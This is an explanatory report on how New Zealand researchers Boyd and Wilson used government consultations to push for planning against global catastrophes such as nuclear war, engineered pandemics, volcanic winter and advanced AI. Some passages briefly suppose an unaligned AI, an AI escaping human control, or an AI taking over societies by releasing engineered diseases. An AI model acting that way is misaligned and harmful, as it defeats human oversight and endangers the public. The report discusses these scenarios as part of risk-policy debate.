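# Adapt Research submissions on New Zealand national risk and long-term policy

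## Who made the submissions and how New Zealand consults

Since 2022 two New Zealand researchers, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, have pressed government agencies to change how the country plans for national risks. Official planning concentrates on familiar local dangers such as earthquakes, floods and storms. Boyd and Wilson want it to cover events that would begin elsewhere and damage much of the world, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. They ask that official briefings name these risks, that one national assessment under an independent overseer compare them with all the others, and that the country secure the food, fuel and other essentials it would need if trade stopped for a long time. They sent some of their work to agencies as submissions, which are written replies to a government consultation, and published some only on a blog or in a journal. The distinction matters when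 judging whether the work had an effect.

Boyd has a doctorate in philosophy and owns Adapt Research, a small consultancy. Wilson is a research professor of public health at the University of Otago in Wellington. Boyd wants the government to spend more in the field his firm works in; he and Wilson declared no competing interests in an earlier article for the journal *Policy Quarterly*. Several of their interventions came from the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat), which they and their colleagues describe in *Submission to the New Zealand Government* as philanthropically funded, non-partisan and independent. Their co-authors on that document were Ben Payne, a disaster researcher at Adapt Research and Massey University, and Sam Ragnarsson, a data specialist. Boyd and Ragnarsson are also trustees of a charity, Islands for the Future of Humanity, which handles public education.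 The charity calls NZCat its previous project on its donations page, Givealittle's *Islands for the Future of Humanity*. According to CharityData's *Islands for the Future of Humanity*, the trust registered in October 2024, took in about NZ$2,300 in the year to March 2026, nearly all of it donations, and spent about NZ$2,800.

### Global catastrophes, hazards and threats

Boyd and Wilson are concerned about global catastrophic risks, which *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025) describes as having "the potential to harm the entire world and overwhelm response capabilities". Their examples include nuclear war, extreme pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions, severe solar storms, worldwide failures of food production, global cyberattacks and catastrophic failures of advanced AI. Most of these would start outside New Zealand and reach it through a chain of other failures,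 when other countries could not spare any help.

Boyd and Wilson concede that each such event is unlikely in any given year. Their argument depends on adding the risks together and looking further ahead. For example, a hypothetical event with a 1% chance of happening each year has roughly a 40% chance of happening at least once in fifty years, and the list includes several such risks. The strength of this argument depends on the yearly figures, which for nuclear war or AI come from expert judgement rather than from counting past cases.

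New Zealand officials also sort national risks by intent. They use "hazard" for a danger without malice behind it, such as an earthquake, and "threat" for a malicious one, such as a cyberattack. Boyd and Wilson commented on two official briefings, one on national security, which concerns threats, and the other on resilience to hazards.

Several global catastrophes are hard to class as either threats or hazards. A nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would be deliberate but might not involve an attack on New Zealand. An engineered virus is a threat if someone releases it on purpose and a hazard if it escapes from a laboratory, though hospitals would treat the same illness in both cases. Boyd and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, when they asked for clear responsibility for risks that begin overseas and are not a "malicious threat to NZ". They also objected that Cabinet's 2022 definitions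 of national security risk had moved away from an approach covering all hazards and all risks.

The official division between threats and hazards is useful because intelligence agencies can help stop an attack but not an earthquake. However, the people who handle threats and those who handle hazards could each assume that a distant war is the other group's responsibility.

### How a comment enters a long-term insights briefing

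Both documents were long-term insights briefings, which are public reports on future trends, risks and options, not government policy. Parliament created this type of briefing in the Public Service Act 2020. In *Survey Insights* (2021), Wendy McGuinness, who heads a research institute in Wellington, called the briefings the country's first new foresight instrument since 1976, when the government formed a Commission for the Future that lasted six years.

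Under those original clauses, the chief executive of every department had to produce a briefing at least once every three years, alone or jointly with other departments. Chief executives had to do this independently of ministers, so persuading a minister would not get a risk into the text.

The department first had to choose a subject and consult the public on it. For the security briefing, nine agencies led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) and the foreign ministry held this consultation in October and November 2021. They chose the subject of engaging "an increasingly diverse Aotearoa New Zealand" on national security. DPMC's *Let's talk about our national security* records 105 submissions from this round and from meetings with particular groups, along with a public survey and four gatherings with leaders of ethnic and faith communities.

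The agencies then released a draft of the security briefing for consultation in October 2022 and received 45 written submissions. People who first encountered the project at this stage could ask the agencies to add a missing risk or improve an argument, but the agencies had fixed the subject long before. The briefing was about how to talk with a diverse public about security, so it was never going to be a list of catastrophic risks.

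The chief executive then had to "take into account any feedback received" when finishing the text. Officials had to consider comments but could still reject them, and the clauses did not require the department to give reasons.

The last stage was in Parliament, where the minister had to present the finished briefing to the House of Representatives. For the security briefing, this happened in May 2023. According to McGuinness, each briefing went to the Governance and Administration Committee, whose MPs could examine it themselves or pass it to another committee. The chief executive, not the minister, answered the MPs' questions. The committee had 90 working days to report, and the House could hold a debate of up to three hours. At this stage, an MP could in principle raise an argument that officials had left out.

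Since an amendment took effect on 3 June 2026, only DPMC's chief executive has a duty to produce a briefing, at least once in each three-year period starting from 1 June 2026. The current text, in New Zealand Legislation's *Public Service Act 2020* (2020), keeps the consultation on a draft, the duty to take feedback into account and the presentation to the House, but no longer provides for consultation on the briefing's subject.

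RNZ's *The House* (2026), a public radio programme about Parliament, reported that the change cut 34 reports to one. It also reported that Hugo Vitalis of the Public Service Commission, which oversees government departments, told MPs that much of the analysis in the Commission's briefing was part of its ordinary work. He suggested that public consultation and scrutiny in Parliament set the briefings apart. RNZ (2025) reported that the Clerk of the House, David Wilson, had raised concerns about the proposal while it was still a bill. Outsiders like Boyd and Nick Wilson can no longer use a statutory consultation round to propose global catastrophe as a subject, and they have one draft to comment on instead of dozens. However, the remaining briefing comes from the department that leads central government work on national risk.

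### How an ordinary consultation differs

When a department wants to change a policy, it usually publishes a discussion document and invites comments, with no briefing to Parliament at the end. DPMC's 2023 consultation on critical infrastructure, such as power, water, transport and telecommunications, is the best example here because NZCat took part and the papers are public. The consultation followed from a commitment in the government's response to the national infrastructure strategy. DPMC asked what the problem was, what hindered resilience and which reforms people would support. It took comments for eight weeks, from 13 June to 8 August, and held sessions in Auckland, Wellington, Christchurch and online.

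DPMC's *Critical Infrastructure Phase 1 Consultation* (2024) lists nearly a hundred submitters by name, with the text each one sent. They include airlines, banks, power companies, councils, Microsoft and "NZCat Adapt Research". The department said it would use the submissions to develop options for regulation, consult again in 2024 (depending on the general election), and then take the results to the government for decisions.

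The two routes suit different requests. An ordinary consultation informs ministers, who can change the law, and the department may recommend that they do. A long-term insights briefing informs public debate, so it is the more natural place to ask officials to acknowledge a risk at all. Boyd and Wilson have used both, sometimes with the same proposals.

### What a submission can achieve, and what anyone can prove

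Long-term insights briefings cannot recommend policies, however good the submissions are. The Act lets a briefing set out the strengths and weaknesses of policy options "without indicating a preference for a particular policy option", and the 2026 amendment did not change that rule. The Public Service Commission's *He Puka Whakamārama i te Pae Tawhiti Long-term Insights Briefings* explains that the rule protects the political neutrality of officials who must serve the next government as well as this one. If Boyd and Wilson ask for a new parliamentary commissioner, a briefing can at most describe the idea fairly among other options, so the lack of a recommendation does not show that officials rejected it.

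Tracing influence is even harder. DPMC's *Building Resilience to Hazards Long-term Insights Briefing* (2025), the notice for the hazards consultation, stated that the published briefing would not identify submitters' feedback. If a draft omits a risk, Boyd and Wilson complain, and the final version includes it, officials may have acted on the complaint, heard the same thing from someone else, or changed their minds after reading the news.

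The same notice points to a partial remedy, since submissions become official information that anyone can request under the Official Information Act 1982. A request could show that the department received a comment, but to show that the comment changed a sentence, a researcher would also need departmental working papers that mention it. Even in the infrastructure consultation, where DPMC published everything, the list of names proves only that DPMC received the submissions.

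### The known interventions

The 2023 infrastructure submission is the only one whose lodged text is public. Adapt Research announced its submissions on the 2025 fuel and infrastructure plans in a blog post, "Building Real Resilience: Our Submissions on NZ's Fuel and Infrastructure Plans". The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) accepted comments on its *Draft Fuel Security Plan* (2025) until 25 August.

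The public record on both long-term insights briefings consists of commentary. In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) assessed the hazards draft six days before the deadline and urged readers to make submissions, but did not say they had made one. They also cite a blog post of 20 November 2022 on the security draft. DPMC says that consultation took place in October, so it is unclear from the dates whether the department received the comments.

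Evidence of a submission is weakest for the Productivity Commission, a government research body that held an inquiry into resilience. No submission text or announcement has been found, only a 2023 post on food security, in an Adapt Research blog listing, that mentions the commission's interest in the subject. On critical minerals, another Adapt Research listing includes a post by Boyd and Wilson about which minerals the country would need after a catastrophe. Both posts are commentary rather than submissions.

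| Date | Consultation | Agency | Authors | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Draft security briefing | DPMC, foreign ministry and seven others | Boyd, Wilson, Payne | Commentary, cited by Wilson and colleagues |
| April 2023 | Resilience inquiry | Productivity Commission | Unclear | Related blog post only (Adapt Research) |
| August 2023 | Critical infrastructure | DPMC | Boyd, Wilson, Payne, Ragnarsson | Lodged text (Boyd and colleagues) and official list (DPMC) |
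| About late 2024 | Critical minerals list | MBIE | Boyd, Wilson | Commentary (Adapt Research) |
| August 2025 | Draft Fuel Security Plan | MBIE | Adapt Research; individuals unclear | Announcement (Adapt Research) |
| 2025 | Draft National Infrastructure Plan | Infrastructure Commission | Adapt Research; individuals unclear | Announcement (Adapt Research) |
| August 2025 | Draft hazards briefing | DPMC and Ministry for the Environment | Wilson, Kerr, Boyd | Commentary (Wilson and colleagues); article that November (Boyd and Wilson) |

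The list is probably incomplete. Several of these pieces discuss AI and pandemics, but it is unclear whether the pair also lodged submissions devoted to either topic. The 2023 infrastructure submission also criticises the Emergency Management Bill of the time for failing to separate what people need to survive from infrastructure that is merely critical.

Other related work was not part of a consultation. Boyd and Wilson wrote about the lessons of the Royal Commission on Covid-19 after it published them, and Adapt Research posted a commentary when MBIE sought a contractor to study fuel security. In September 2025 Environment Canterbury, a regional council, invited a presentation to support its food resilience strategy.

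The latest item is a media release from May 2026, during the Hormuz fuel crisis, which Scoop carried as *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*. In it, Boyd said that he and his colleagues had published on the country's fuel vulnerability in 2023, and that the foreign ministry had modelled "this exact scenario" in July 2025. Officials had no duty to consider the release because it was not a reply to a consultation.

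## Getting AI, nuclear war and extreme pandemics into official briefings

Boyd and Wilson want officials who write about New Zealand's future to name the worst things that could happen. They asked for this in response to the draft security briefing in 2022 and the draft hazards briefing in 2025. Both times, officials changed the text in that direction, but by less than Boyd and Wilson had asked.

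### The security briefing

In the draft security briefing, officials expected four global trends to shape the country's security over the next 10 to 15 years: growing competition between countries, technological change, climate change, and the effects of Covid-19 and later pandemics. Boyd, Payne and Wilson replied in a commentary on the website of the Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC), which Wilson co-directs. They thought the draft was a good start but wanted it to spell out each trend's tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but far worse than the expected one. Competition between countries could lead to nuclear war, and technology could produce "unaligned" AI, which would pursue goals that people did not intend. The other two tail risks were extreme climate change and a catastrophic pandemic.

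They asked the agencies to state all four explicitly and analyse at least one in detail, suggesting nuclear war. They argued that security assessments suffer from groupthink and depend heavily on which scenarios officials choose, so a "provocative, though plausible" catastrophe would broaden the discussion. They added that if "unlikely" means a 1% chance each year, such catastrophes are "almost inevitable" this century. That is true only for several risks combined. At 1% a year, one risk had about a 54% chance of happening by the end of the century, while four independent risks had about a 96% chance of producing at least one catastrophe.

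The three also disliked how the agencies had picked their subjects. Officials had drawn partly on a survey of more than 1,000 people, and the threats that worry people may not be the ones most likely to harm them. Officials had also published little about rare disasters, so respondents had little information about them. DPMC later explained that the final version was meant to capture the concerns people had "most commonly cited". That approach makes rare catastrophes less likely to be included, since few people think to mention them.

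It is still unclear whether the three sent in their comments, but they had time to do so. According to DPMC's summary, the consultation ran from 1 to 22 November, closing two days after their blog post.

In its summary of the 45 submissions, DPMC reported that "some submitters" wanted more on biological risks and AI in the passage on global trends, and that officials had amended the briefing to include this. The summary does not name these submitters, who may or may not have included Boyd and his colleagues.

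The amendment was small. In the October draft, DPMC wrote that technology would bring benefits along with "new risks and challenges", but named no technologies in that passage. In the final version of March 2023, it gave AI, biotechnology and augmented reality as examples, and warned that others might use new technologies "for malicious and harmful purposes". The pandemic trend remained a single line about the effects of Covid-19 and "future pandemics". Officials seem to have treated the mention of biotechnology as their response on biological risk.

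This is quite different from what Boyd, Payne and Wilson wanted. A criminal or hostile state using AI is a familiar security problem with a new tool, but unaligned AI could be dangerous without any malicious user. The trends passage in the final version names none of their four extreme outcomes. The gloomiest of three imagined futures does include an "ever-present threat that a nuclear weapon could be used", but that sentence was already in the draft, so it did not result from any submission on the draft. It also concerns the use of one weapon, not a war that cuts off New Zealand's trade.

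Officials' other amendments were similarly small. For example, when submitters asked for more on social cohesion, officials added a few words about trust between people to two of the imagined futures. The single sentence on AI is therefore not evidence that officials snubbed people worried about AI in particular.

Boyd and Wilson took the same list of risks to politicians and the public. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *The need for long-term thinking*, argued that short-term policymaking weakened the country's capacity to respond to risks such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI. Before the 2023 election PHCC surveyed the five parties then in Parliament, and Wilson said that their answers showed inadequate concern, according to Scoop's *Will NZ’s Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*

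Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, then reported that most New Zealanders they surveyed supported government planning for such risks. That result complicates the officials' reliance on common concerns, because people may want the government to plan for an AI disaster even if they don't bring it up unprompted. However, people can support a plan in a survey without giving anything up, and money spent on it would have to come from somewhere else.

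### Four omissions in the hazards draft

Wilson and colleagues published their critique of the hazards draft on 21 August 2025. They praised its discussion of trade-offs and its argument for preventing harm instead of paying for repairs, but listed four omissions.

Wilson and colleagues began with AI. The draft of DPMC and Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025) describes AI mostly as a helpful tool, with examples such as software that detects tiny earthquakes, phone alerts that warn of shaking within seconds, and analysis of drone images after a disaster. It also mentions two dangers: dependence on a few makers of advanced chips and the spread of false information. Wilson and colleagues wanted officials to consider much worse cases, including cyberattacks, interference with the control of nuclear weapons, and an AI system that takes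 over human societies by releasing several engineered diseases at once.

They proposed that New Zealand work with like-minded countries on AI treaties and strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation. Those defences are useful but would do little against the takeover scenario. The authors rely on the treaties and the pandemic measures further down their list for that.

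They also objected that the draft did not mention nuclear war or nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, cools the climate and ruins harvests. They wanted New Zealand to help revive disarmament efforts and get nuclear weapons taken off high alert. They also wanted it to prepare for a catastrophe on that scale in case those efforts failed, using research already done on New Zealand.

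A very large volcanic eruption can also block sunlight, even on the other side of the world. The draft covered only local volcanoes, at Taranaki and in Auckland. Wilson and colleagues pointed to the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused crop failures and famine in several countries and may have cooled New Zealand too. Many of the preparations for such an eruption would also serve for nuclear winter.

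Wilson and colleagues had a narrower complaint about pandemics, because the draft already described a highly infectious and virulent disease that might appear about once in 200 years. If nobody acted to limit it, it could kill 375,000 to 450,000 people, or up to roughly one New Zealander in twelve. They said the draft did not cover how the danger is changing as advances in AI and biotechnology make severe engineered pandemics more likely.

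Their proposed measures form a sequence of defences:

- **Prevention:** New Zealand would support stronger pandemic treaties and an upgrade of the international convention against biological weapons.
- **Detection:** Laboratories would sequence the genetic material in sewage, which can reveal a new germ before doctors know to test for it.
- **Border closure:** The government would be ready to shut the border quickly.
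- **Elimination:** If the disease got in first, stay-at-home orders would aim to stop all spread within the country.
- **Protective equipment:** People who supply food or run the electricity grid cannot stay at home, so they would need masks and other protection to keep working.

The last item matters because a lockdown cannot continue if it stops the food supply. An elimination strategy therefore depends on keeping a fairly small group of workers safe.

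### What changed by November

Boyd and Wilson (2026) confirmed in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* that they had made a submission on the draft as well as publishing their critique. No public copy of the submission has surfaced, so its contents are known only from their description. They say they asked for coverage of conflict, advanced AI, bioengineered pandemics and supervolcanoes, among other things.

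At least one other submitter, OraTaiao, published its requests. OraTaiao is a group of health professionals concerned with climate change, and its *Submission on Building Resilience to Hazards Long-term Insights Briefing* (2025) sets out six recommendations. The table compares the draft with the final version of DPMC and Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), and shows who is known to have asked for each change.

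| Subject | August 2025 draft | November 2025 final | Known requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Taranaki and Auckland | Adds a Tambora-scale eruption and its worldwide effects | Wilson and colleagues; Boyd and Wilson |
| Meaning of resilience | Ability to absorb, adapt to, recover from and transform through shocks | Adds preventing or minimising shocks, and the aim of improving people's safety, security and prosperity | None known |
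| Basic needs | Not in the discussion of what resilience means | Access to food, shelter, water and electricity in a crisis | Boyd and Wilson |
| Forces that shape resilience | No separate list | Institutions, knowledge, cooperation, trust and geography | Boyd and Wilson; OraTaiao wanted additions to the same section |
| Public decisions | Community preparedness and local supplies | Adds deliberative democracy | Boyd and Wilson, in an article that November |
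| Treaty of Waitangi and fairness | Not in the discussion of what resilience means | Treaty as a foundation for planning; all communities able to cope | OraTaiao |

The volcano passage is Boyd and Wilson's clearest gain. Officials wrote that eruptions of this size happen once or twice per thousand years and can cause a "volcanic winter" with widespread crop failures and damage to supply chains. They called the chance "very small but real". That is fair for a single year, but their figures imply a chance of roughly 10% to 18% per century.

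They did not take up the related danger that smaller eruptions could also cause a global crisis if they occurred near one of the narrow places where trade and communications concentrate. Boyd and Wilson compared this to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

Boyd and Wilson had asked officials to plan for continuous food, water, shelter, energy, communications and transport. The final version lists food, water, shelter and electricity as basic needs, but not communications or transport. It refers to access "during a crisis" without specifying how long the crisis might last.

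The change Boyd and Wilson valued most was the new list of forces that shape resilience. The draft's section headed "Forces that shape risk and resilience" was almost entirely about risk. The draft contained little about New Zealand's island geography, food production and renewable energy, which are advantages that a government can build on.

The passage on deliberative democracy covers methods in which ordinary citizens study and discuss a question before giving their view, and gives the example of a citizens' assembly on Auckland's water supply. Boyd and Wilson welcomed it because disaster planning involves choices that experts cannot settle alone, such as how much spare capacity to pay for.

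### Did the submission cause the changes?

Boyd and Wilson placed their requests beside the new text, wrote that the final version did "exactly that" on the forces that shape resilience, and credited the officials. They did not claim outright that their submission had led to the changes, but a reader could easily conclude that it had.

Someone who knew only about OraTaiao's submission could make an equally good case for its influence. Its first recommendation was to add the Treaty as a foundation of resilience, and the final version calls the Treaty "a foundational framework for resilience planning". OraTaiao also asked for more on equity, and officials added a passage on fairness. Both groups asked for changes to the section on forces, although OraTaiao's public summary does not specify the additions it wanted.

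The mention of Tambora is the strongest evidence of influence because it is so specific. The critique pointed out that the draft omitted this eruption, and three months later the text included it. But Tambora is the standard example of a volcanic winter, so any volcanologist who wrote in would probably have mentioned it too. The journal article by Boyd and Wilson is less likely to have influenced the final briefing, since both came out in the same month.

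### Why AI and war stayed out

Officials fixed only the volcanic omission, which was the only one of the four that plainly concerned a natural hazard. The pandemic section kept its two scenarios and their death tolls, and did not mention engineered diseases. DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment said they left out AI and war because the briefing would "only focus on hazards". They classed armed conflict and disruption from AI and biotechnology as threats, and referred readers to the 2023 security briefing in a footnote.

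A reader who follows that footnote will find little on AI beyond the short addition from 2023 in the passage on global trends and a mention of deepfakes in the section on disinformation. Boyd and Wilson made a similar complaint about war, arguing that the security briefing treats international conflict as a broad trend and does not work out how a severe loss of trade or energy would affect a remote country that depends on imports.

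They accepted that limiting the briefing to hazards was "understandable administratively", but argued that it left an important gap in the analysis. They wrote that some global risks are neither natural hazards nor malicious threats to New Zealand.

In principle, the official categories of threat and hazard cover every danger, because any danger either involves malice or does not. But the official examples do not follow that logic. An AI system that fails and brings down power and payment networks involves no malice, so by the official definition it should be a hazard, yet the briefing lists disruption from AI among the malicious threats. A distant war also counts as a threat, even when nobody is directing malice at New Zealand.

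Even so, Boyd and Wilson called the final version "substantially better" than the draft. They counted three of its six major hazards as potentially global: pandemics, volcanic activity and space weather. Their remaining requests were mostly about public information, which they found scattered across agencies. They asked for a public list of possible protective measures to accompany the official list of risks, so that people could debate which measures to fund. The list could be organised by consequence, since many different catastrophes would cause harm through reduced sunlight, lost infrastructure or the spread of disease.

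### AI and pandemic policy beyond the briefings

Boyd and Wilson explain their position on AI more fully in their journal article than in either critique. Their main concern there is that AI could cause sudden failures across connected systems such as electricity, transport and finance, or that people could lose the ability to make decisions for themselves. They suggest that humans keep oversight of critical systems and have "kill switches" to shut AI down. They also want systems built in separate modules, so that one fault cannot stop everything, and more investment in AI safety research and in New Zealand's own technology.

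New Zealand could do much of this without waiting for other countries, which is an advantage over a treaty. The measures would limit the damage an AI failure could do inside the country, but they would not stop a company or government overseas from building something dangerous. Of these measures, investment in domestic technology may be the hardest to achieve. Officials wrote in the hazards draft that New Zealand, like most countries, could not afford to protect its supply of advanced technologies by producing them at home.

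In November 2024, Wilson, Boyd and others proposed a pandemic cooperation agreement between New Zealand and Australia. New Zealand imports almost all of its pandemic vaccines and protective equipment, and the countries that make them might keep them in a severe pandemic. In the journal article, Boyd and Wilson suggested that the two countries cooperate on making vaccines.

The Royal Commission on Covid-19, which published its second and final report on 10 March 2026, gave this work new support. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues including Wilson but not Boyd, responded the same day. It emphasised that both of the commission's reports had endorsed New Zealand's use of elimination against Covid-19, and argued from this for a standing process to close the border quickly whenever a new disease passes a set level of infectiousness and severity. It also repeated the call for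 an agreement with Australia and suggested a national centre for disease control.

To support the strategy, Baker and colleagues pointed out that New Zealand, Australia, Singapore, Taiwan and China reported low or even negative excess mortality in the first two years of the pandemic, and that countries using this approach did not suffer worse economic harm. Four of those five places are islands, which can control their borders more easily than most, so the comparison supports the strategy more strongly for New Zealand than for countries with long land borders.

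The commission, more cautious than its supporters, warned that elimination strategies are "difficult to exit" and recommended that governments present them as temporary from the start and review them regularly. It also wanted a dedicated pandemic law that sets out emergency powers and their limits. Such a law could set a fixed threshold for closing the border, but Parliament would have to decide who declares that the threshold has been met and when the border reopens.

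The government already had a programme under way when the commission finished. According to DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment, work on disease surveillance, stockpiles and coordination began in 2023, and officials started introducing it in stages in 2025. The surveillance work overlaps with what Wilson and colleagues wanted. In March 2026, Baker and colleagues were still asking for the border process and the agreement with Australia.

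## One national risk assessment with an independent overseer

Boyd and Wilson want a national risk assessment that compares the likelihood and consequences of every major risk to New Zealand, and an independent official to oversee it. The government could use the assessment to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, which it can't do from a briefing that only names the catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson say their project's 2023 report called the assessment the most critical action New Zealand could take, even ahead of an updated fuel plan.

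Adapt Research argues that a few extreme events cause most of the harm from disasters, and that officials who assess hazards and threats separately will miss some of those events. Only a single assessment covering both would let the government spend money where it prevents the most harm. The public can approve that spending only if it can see the assessment.

### Do a few events cause most of the harm?

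In their 2023 infrastructure submission, Boyd and colleagues wrote, without giving a source, that Covid-19 had caused 95% of all disaster deaths this century. Two years later, Boyd and Wilson cited an estimate of 27 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by June 2023. If those were 95% of the total, all other disasters since 2000 killed about 1.4 million people. That is plausible for earthquakes, storms and floods, but neither publication gives a total to check it against. The share would also be lower if deaths from wars or AIDS counted as disaster deaths.

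The submission made a similar claim about economic damage, which is harder to support. In the 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson cited a United Nations report that put direct disaster losses at US$200 billion a year by 2020, or about US$2 trillion a year including knock-on effects and ecosystem damage. At the higher rate, ten years of disasters would cost US$20 trillion. Boyd and Wilson put the cost of Covid-19 at "many trillions", so the pandemic may not dwarf other disasters in cost as it does in deaths.

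### How likely is a catastrophe this century?

In their 2022 commentary for PHCC, Boyd, Payne and Wilson called catastrophe "almost inevitable" this century if the risk is 1% a year. That is true of four such risks combined, but not of one. The chance of avoiding a single risk for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 46% (0.99^78). The chance of avoiding all four is about 4% (0.99^312).

The calculation for four risks assumes that they are independent, but a war between major powers might make an engineered pandemic more likely. If the four catastrophes always struck together, the chance of any catastrophe would fall to 54%, the figure for one risk, though the result would be much worse.

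The 1% figure matters even more, because DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment gave frequencies below 1% a year for both a severe pandemic and a Tambora-scale eruption.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| One risk at 1% a year | 54% |
| Four independent risks at 1% a year | 96% |
| Four independent risks at 0.1% a year | 27% |
| Severe pandemic and Tambora-scale eruption, at the official rates | 37–42% |

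The official rates imply a chance of catastrophe of around 40%, which is high enough to justify planning. A figure near 96% depends on adding nuclear war, AI and other risks whose yearly odds are much less certain.

### Why Cabinet narrowed national security

According to DPMC's *National Resilience System Handbook* (2026), New Zealand's Cabinet adopted a definition of national security in 2001 that covered all hazards and all threats. In 2022 and 2023, Cabinet decided that the national security system needed a tighter focus on threats because the security environment had become "fundamentally more challenging". National security now means protecting the country from malicious threats.

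Boyd and Payne responded to two of the Cabinet papers in a post. Its title in Adapt Research's blog listing describes a security strategy as "one part of a National Risk Approach". In the PHCC commentary, they and Wilson predicted that some major risks would be covered by neither the new security system nor the National Emergency Management Agency.

At the time, DPMC was consulting the public on the country's first National Security Strategy, as part of the government's response to the 2019 terrorist attack on two Christchurch mosques. DPMC's *Kōrero on the development of Aotearoa New Zealand's first national security strategy* (2022) reports that many participants supported a concept centred on threats, while noting that it still left room for the security effects of broader issues such as climate change. DPMC received submissions from about 57 individuals and eight organisations, and held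 meetings and webinars. None of its six survey questions directly addressed narrowing the definition, so the consultation is weak evidence that the public wanted the change. The resulting strategy covers 2023 to 2028 and guides the security agencies.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower definition. Security agencies do much of their work in secret, and Boyd and Wilson themselves complained in 2021 that DPMC's risk team tended towards "securitisation rather than openness". Officials may find it easier to discuss pandemics and earthquakes in public if they do not treat them as security matters.

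Cabinet also kept a system that covers all risks, which officials renamed the National Resilience System in 2024. That December, Cabinet agreed a framework for managing hazards and threats together. The separation that Boyd, Payne and Wilson feared was therefore only partial.

### What the National Risk Register covers

The National Risk Register lists hazards and threats together. DPMC earlier counted 42 risks on it. The version in the final hazards briefing had 14 hazards and 11 threats. DPMC now counts 28 risks in the same 25 entries, because the critical infrastructure entry covers water, telecommunications, transport and energy.

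A single list can still have gaps. The register does not mention nuclear war, and its entry on armed conflict covers only conflicts to which the government decides to commit the Defence Force or other national capabilities. A nuclear war that New Zealand stayed out of would not qualify. Its effect on imports, the consequence that worries Boyd and Wilson most, would come under "major trade disruption", where DPMC gives armed conflict and pandemics as possible causes.

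Its coverage of other catastrophes is less complete. The volcanic entry lists ash, lava, mudflows and gas, but not a cooler climate that ruins harvests. The entry on emerging technology covers the adoption and misuse of AI, but its AI examples are cyberattacks and disinformation. An AI system that escapes human control could fit under "adoption", but nothing in the description suggests that officials had this in mind.

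DPMC describes each risk and names the agencies that coordinate work on it, but it does not publish how likely each risk is or how many people it could kill. In 2026, Boyd and Wilson called this "a list of bad things" and asked for likelihoods, worked scenarios and current plans.

Officials may already have some of this material. According to DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience Framework* (2026), the register's purposes include identifying major consequences, gaps in risk management and priorities for action. The public version of the register contains almost none of this information.

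### Comparing the value of different measures

In the PHCC commentary, Boyd, Payne and Wilson wanted officials to compare measures for reducing national risks the way health economists compare treatments. They pointed to a league table of health measures in New Zealand and Australia, and argued that the cost of preventing a death probably varies widely between national risks too. If so, the government could save more lives by moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones.

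To take an invented example, suppose a sum spent on flood protection would save two lives a year on average. The same sum spent on protective equipment might save 1,000 lives in a pandemic that comes once in 200 years. That averages five lives a year, so the equipment is the better purchase. But if the pandemic comes only once in 2,000 years, the average falls to one life every two years, and flood protection is better.

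A number that nobody knows well can therefore reverse the ranking. Boyd and Wilson warned in 2021 that risk registers can give a false impression of precision, and in 2025 they cited research showing that neighbouring European countries rate the same cross-border risks very differently. They want governments to publish their assumptions so that outside experts can challenge them. They also favour measures that would help in many catastrophes, which are worth having even if officials cannot put an exact probability on each catastrophe.

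Officials also need a scale that separates large disasters from enormous ones. Boyd and colleagues objected to a model in DPMC's 2023 infrastructure discussion document because it rated 10 deaths as "extreme". Under that model, an accident that killed 10 people would get the same rating as Covid-19, which had by then killed more than 3,000 New Zealanders, or the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 9,000.

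They raised this in answer to a question about ranking infrastructure assets. A low ceiling may be reasonable there, since the failure of one asset would rarely kill hundreds of people. A national assessment needs a higher ceiling, because the government's figure for an unmitigated severe pandemic is at least 375,000 deaths.

### Does the public need to see the assessment?

In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) argued for publishing the register, which was still secret at the time. They said that once a government tells people about a risk, it has to act on it or openly accept it, and that publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and suggest solutions. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some details that would expose security weaknesses or damage relations with other countries.

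Governments spend large sums on defence and intelligence without publishing the assessments behind them, so the public can approve spending without seeing the assessment. The argument for publication is stronger for a catastrophe that most voters have never considered, because they have little reason to pay higher taxes for protection against it until someone explains the danger.

When DPMC (2023) released a draft National Risk Report, it warned that the document was "considerably out-of-date" and pointed to the Christchurch attack, Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The draft therefore does not give the government's current view of those risks.

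### A law and a commissioner

Boyd and colleagues proposed a law that would require the government to assess all national risks regularly and in public. They modelled it on the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act 2022, which they say defines both catastrophic risks and people's basic needs. As an alternative, they suggested a National Risk Assessment and Response Act, which would require the government to consult the public, outside experts and Australia. Either law could also require the government to invest in whatever the assessment showed to be missing.

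Boyd and colleagues preferred to put a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks in charge of the assessment. New Zealand already has a similar commissioner for the environment, who works for Parliament and is independent of ministers. They said a national Chief Risk Officer could do the job instead, carrying out the assessment and coordinating the agencies and regulators involved.

In the 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson judged possible overseers by whether they would be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. They concluded that no existing body met all seven criteria. The table gives their main points about five of the options.

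| Option | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DPMC's risk team | Close to the Prime Minister and works across agencies | Secretive, and open to political use |
| Auditor-General | Apolitical, with wide powers, and reports to Parliament | Risk might get little attention beside auditing |
| Select committee of MPs | Can hold inquiries and is likely to last | Political, and tied to elections |
| Chief Science Advisor's office | Could offer specialist skills to every ministry | Priorities change with the adviser or the government |
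| New commissioner | Independent, with duties set by law | Outside the core of government, which could ignore the advice |

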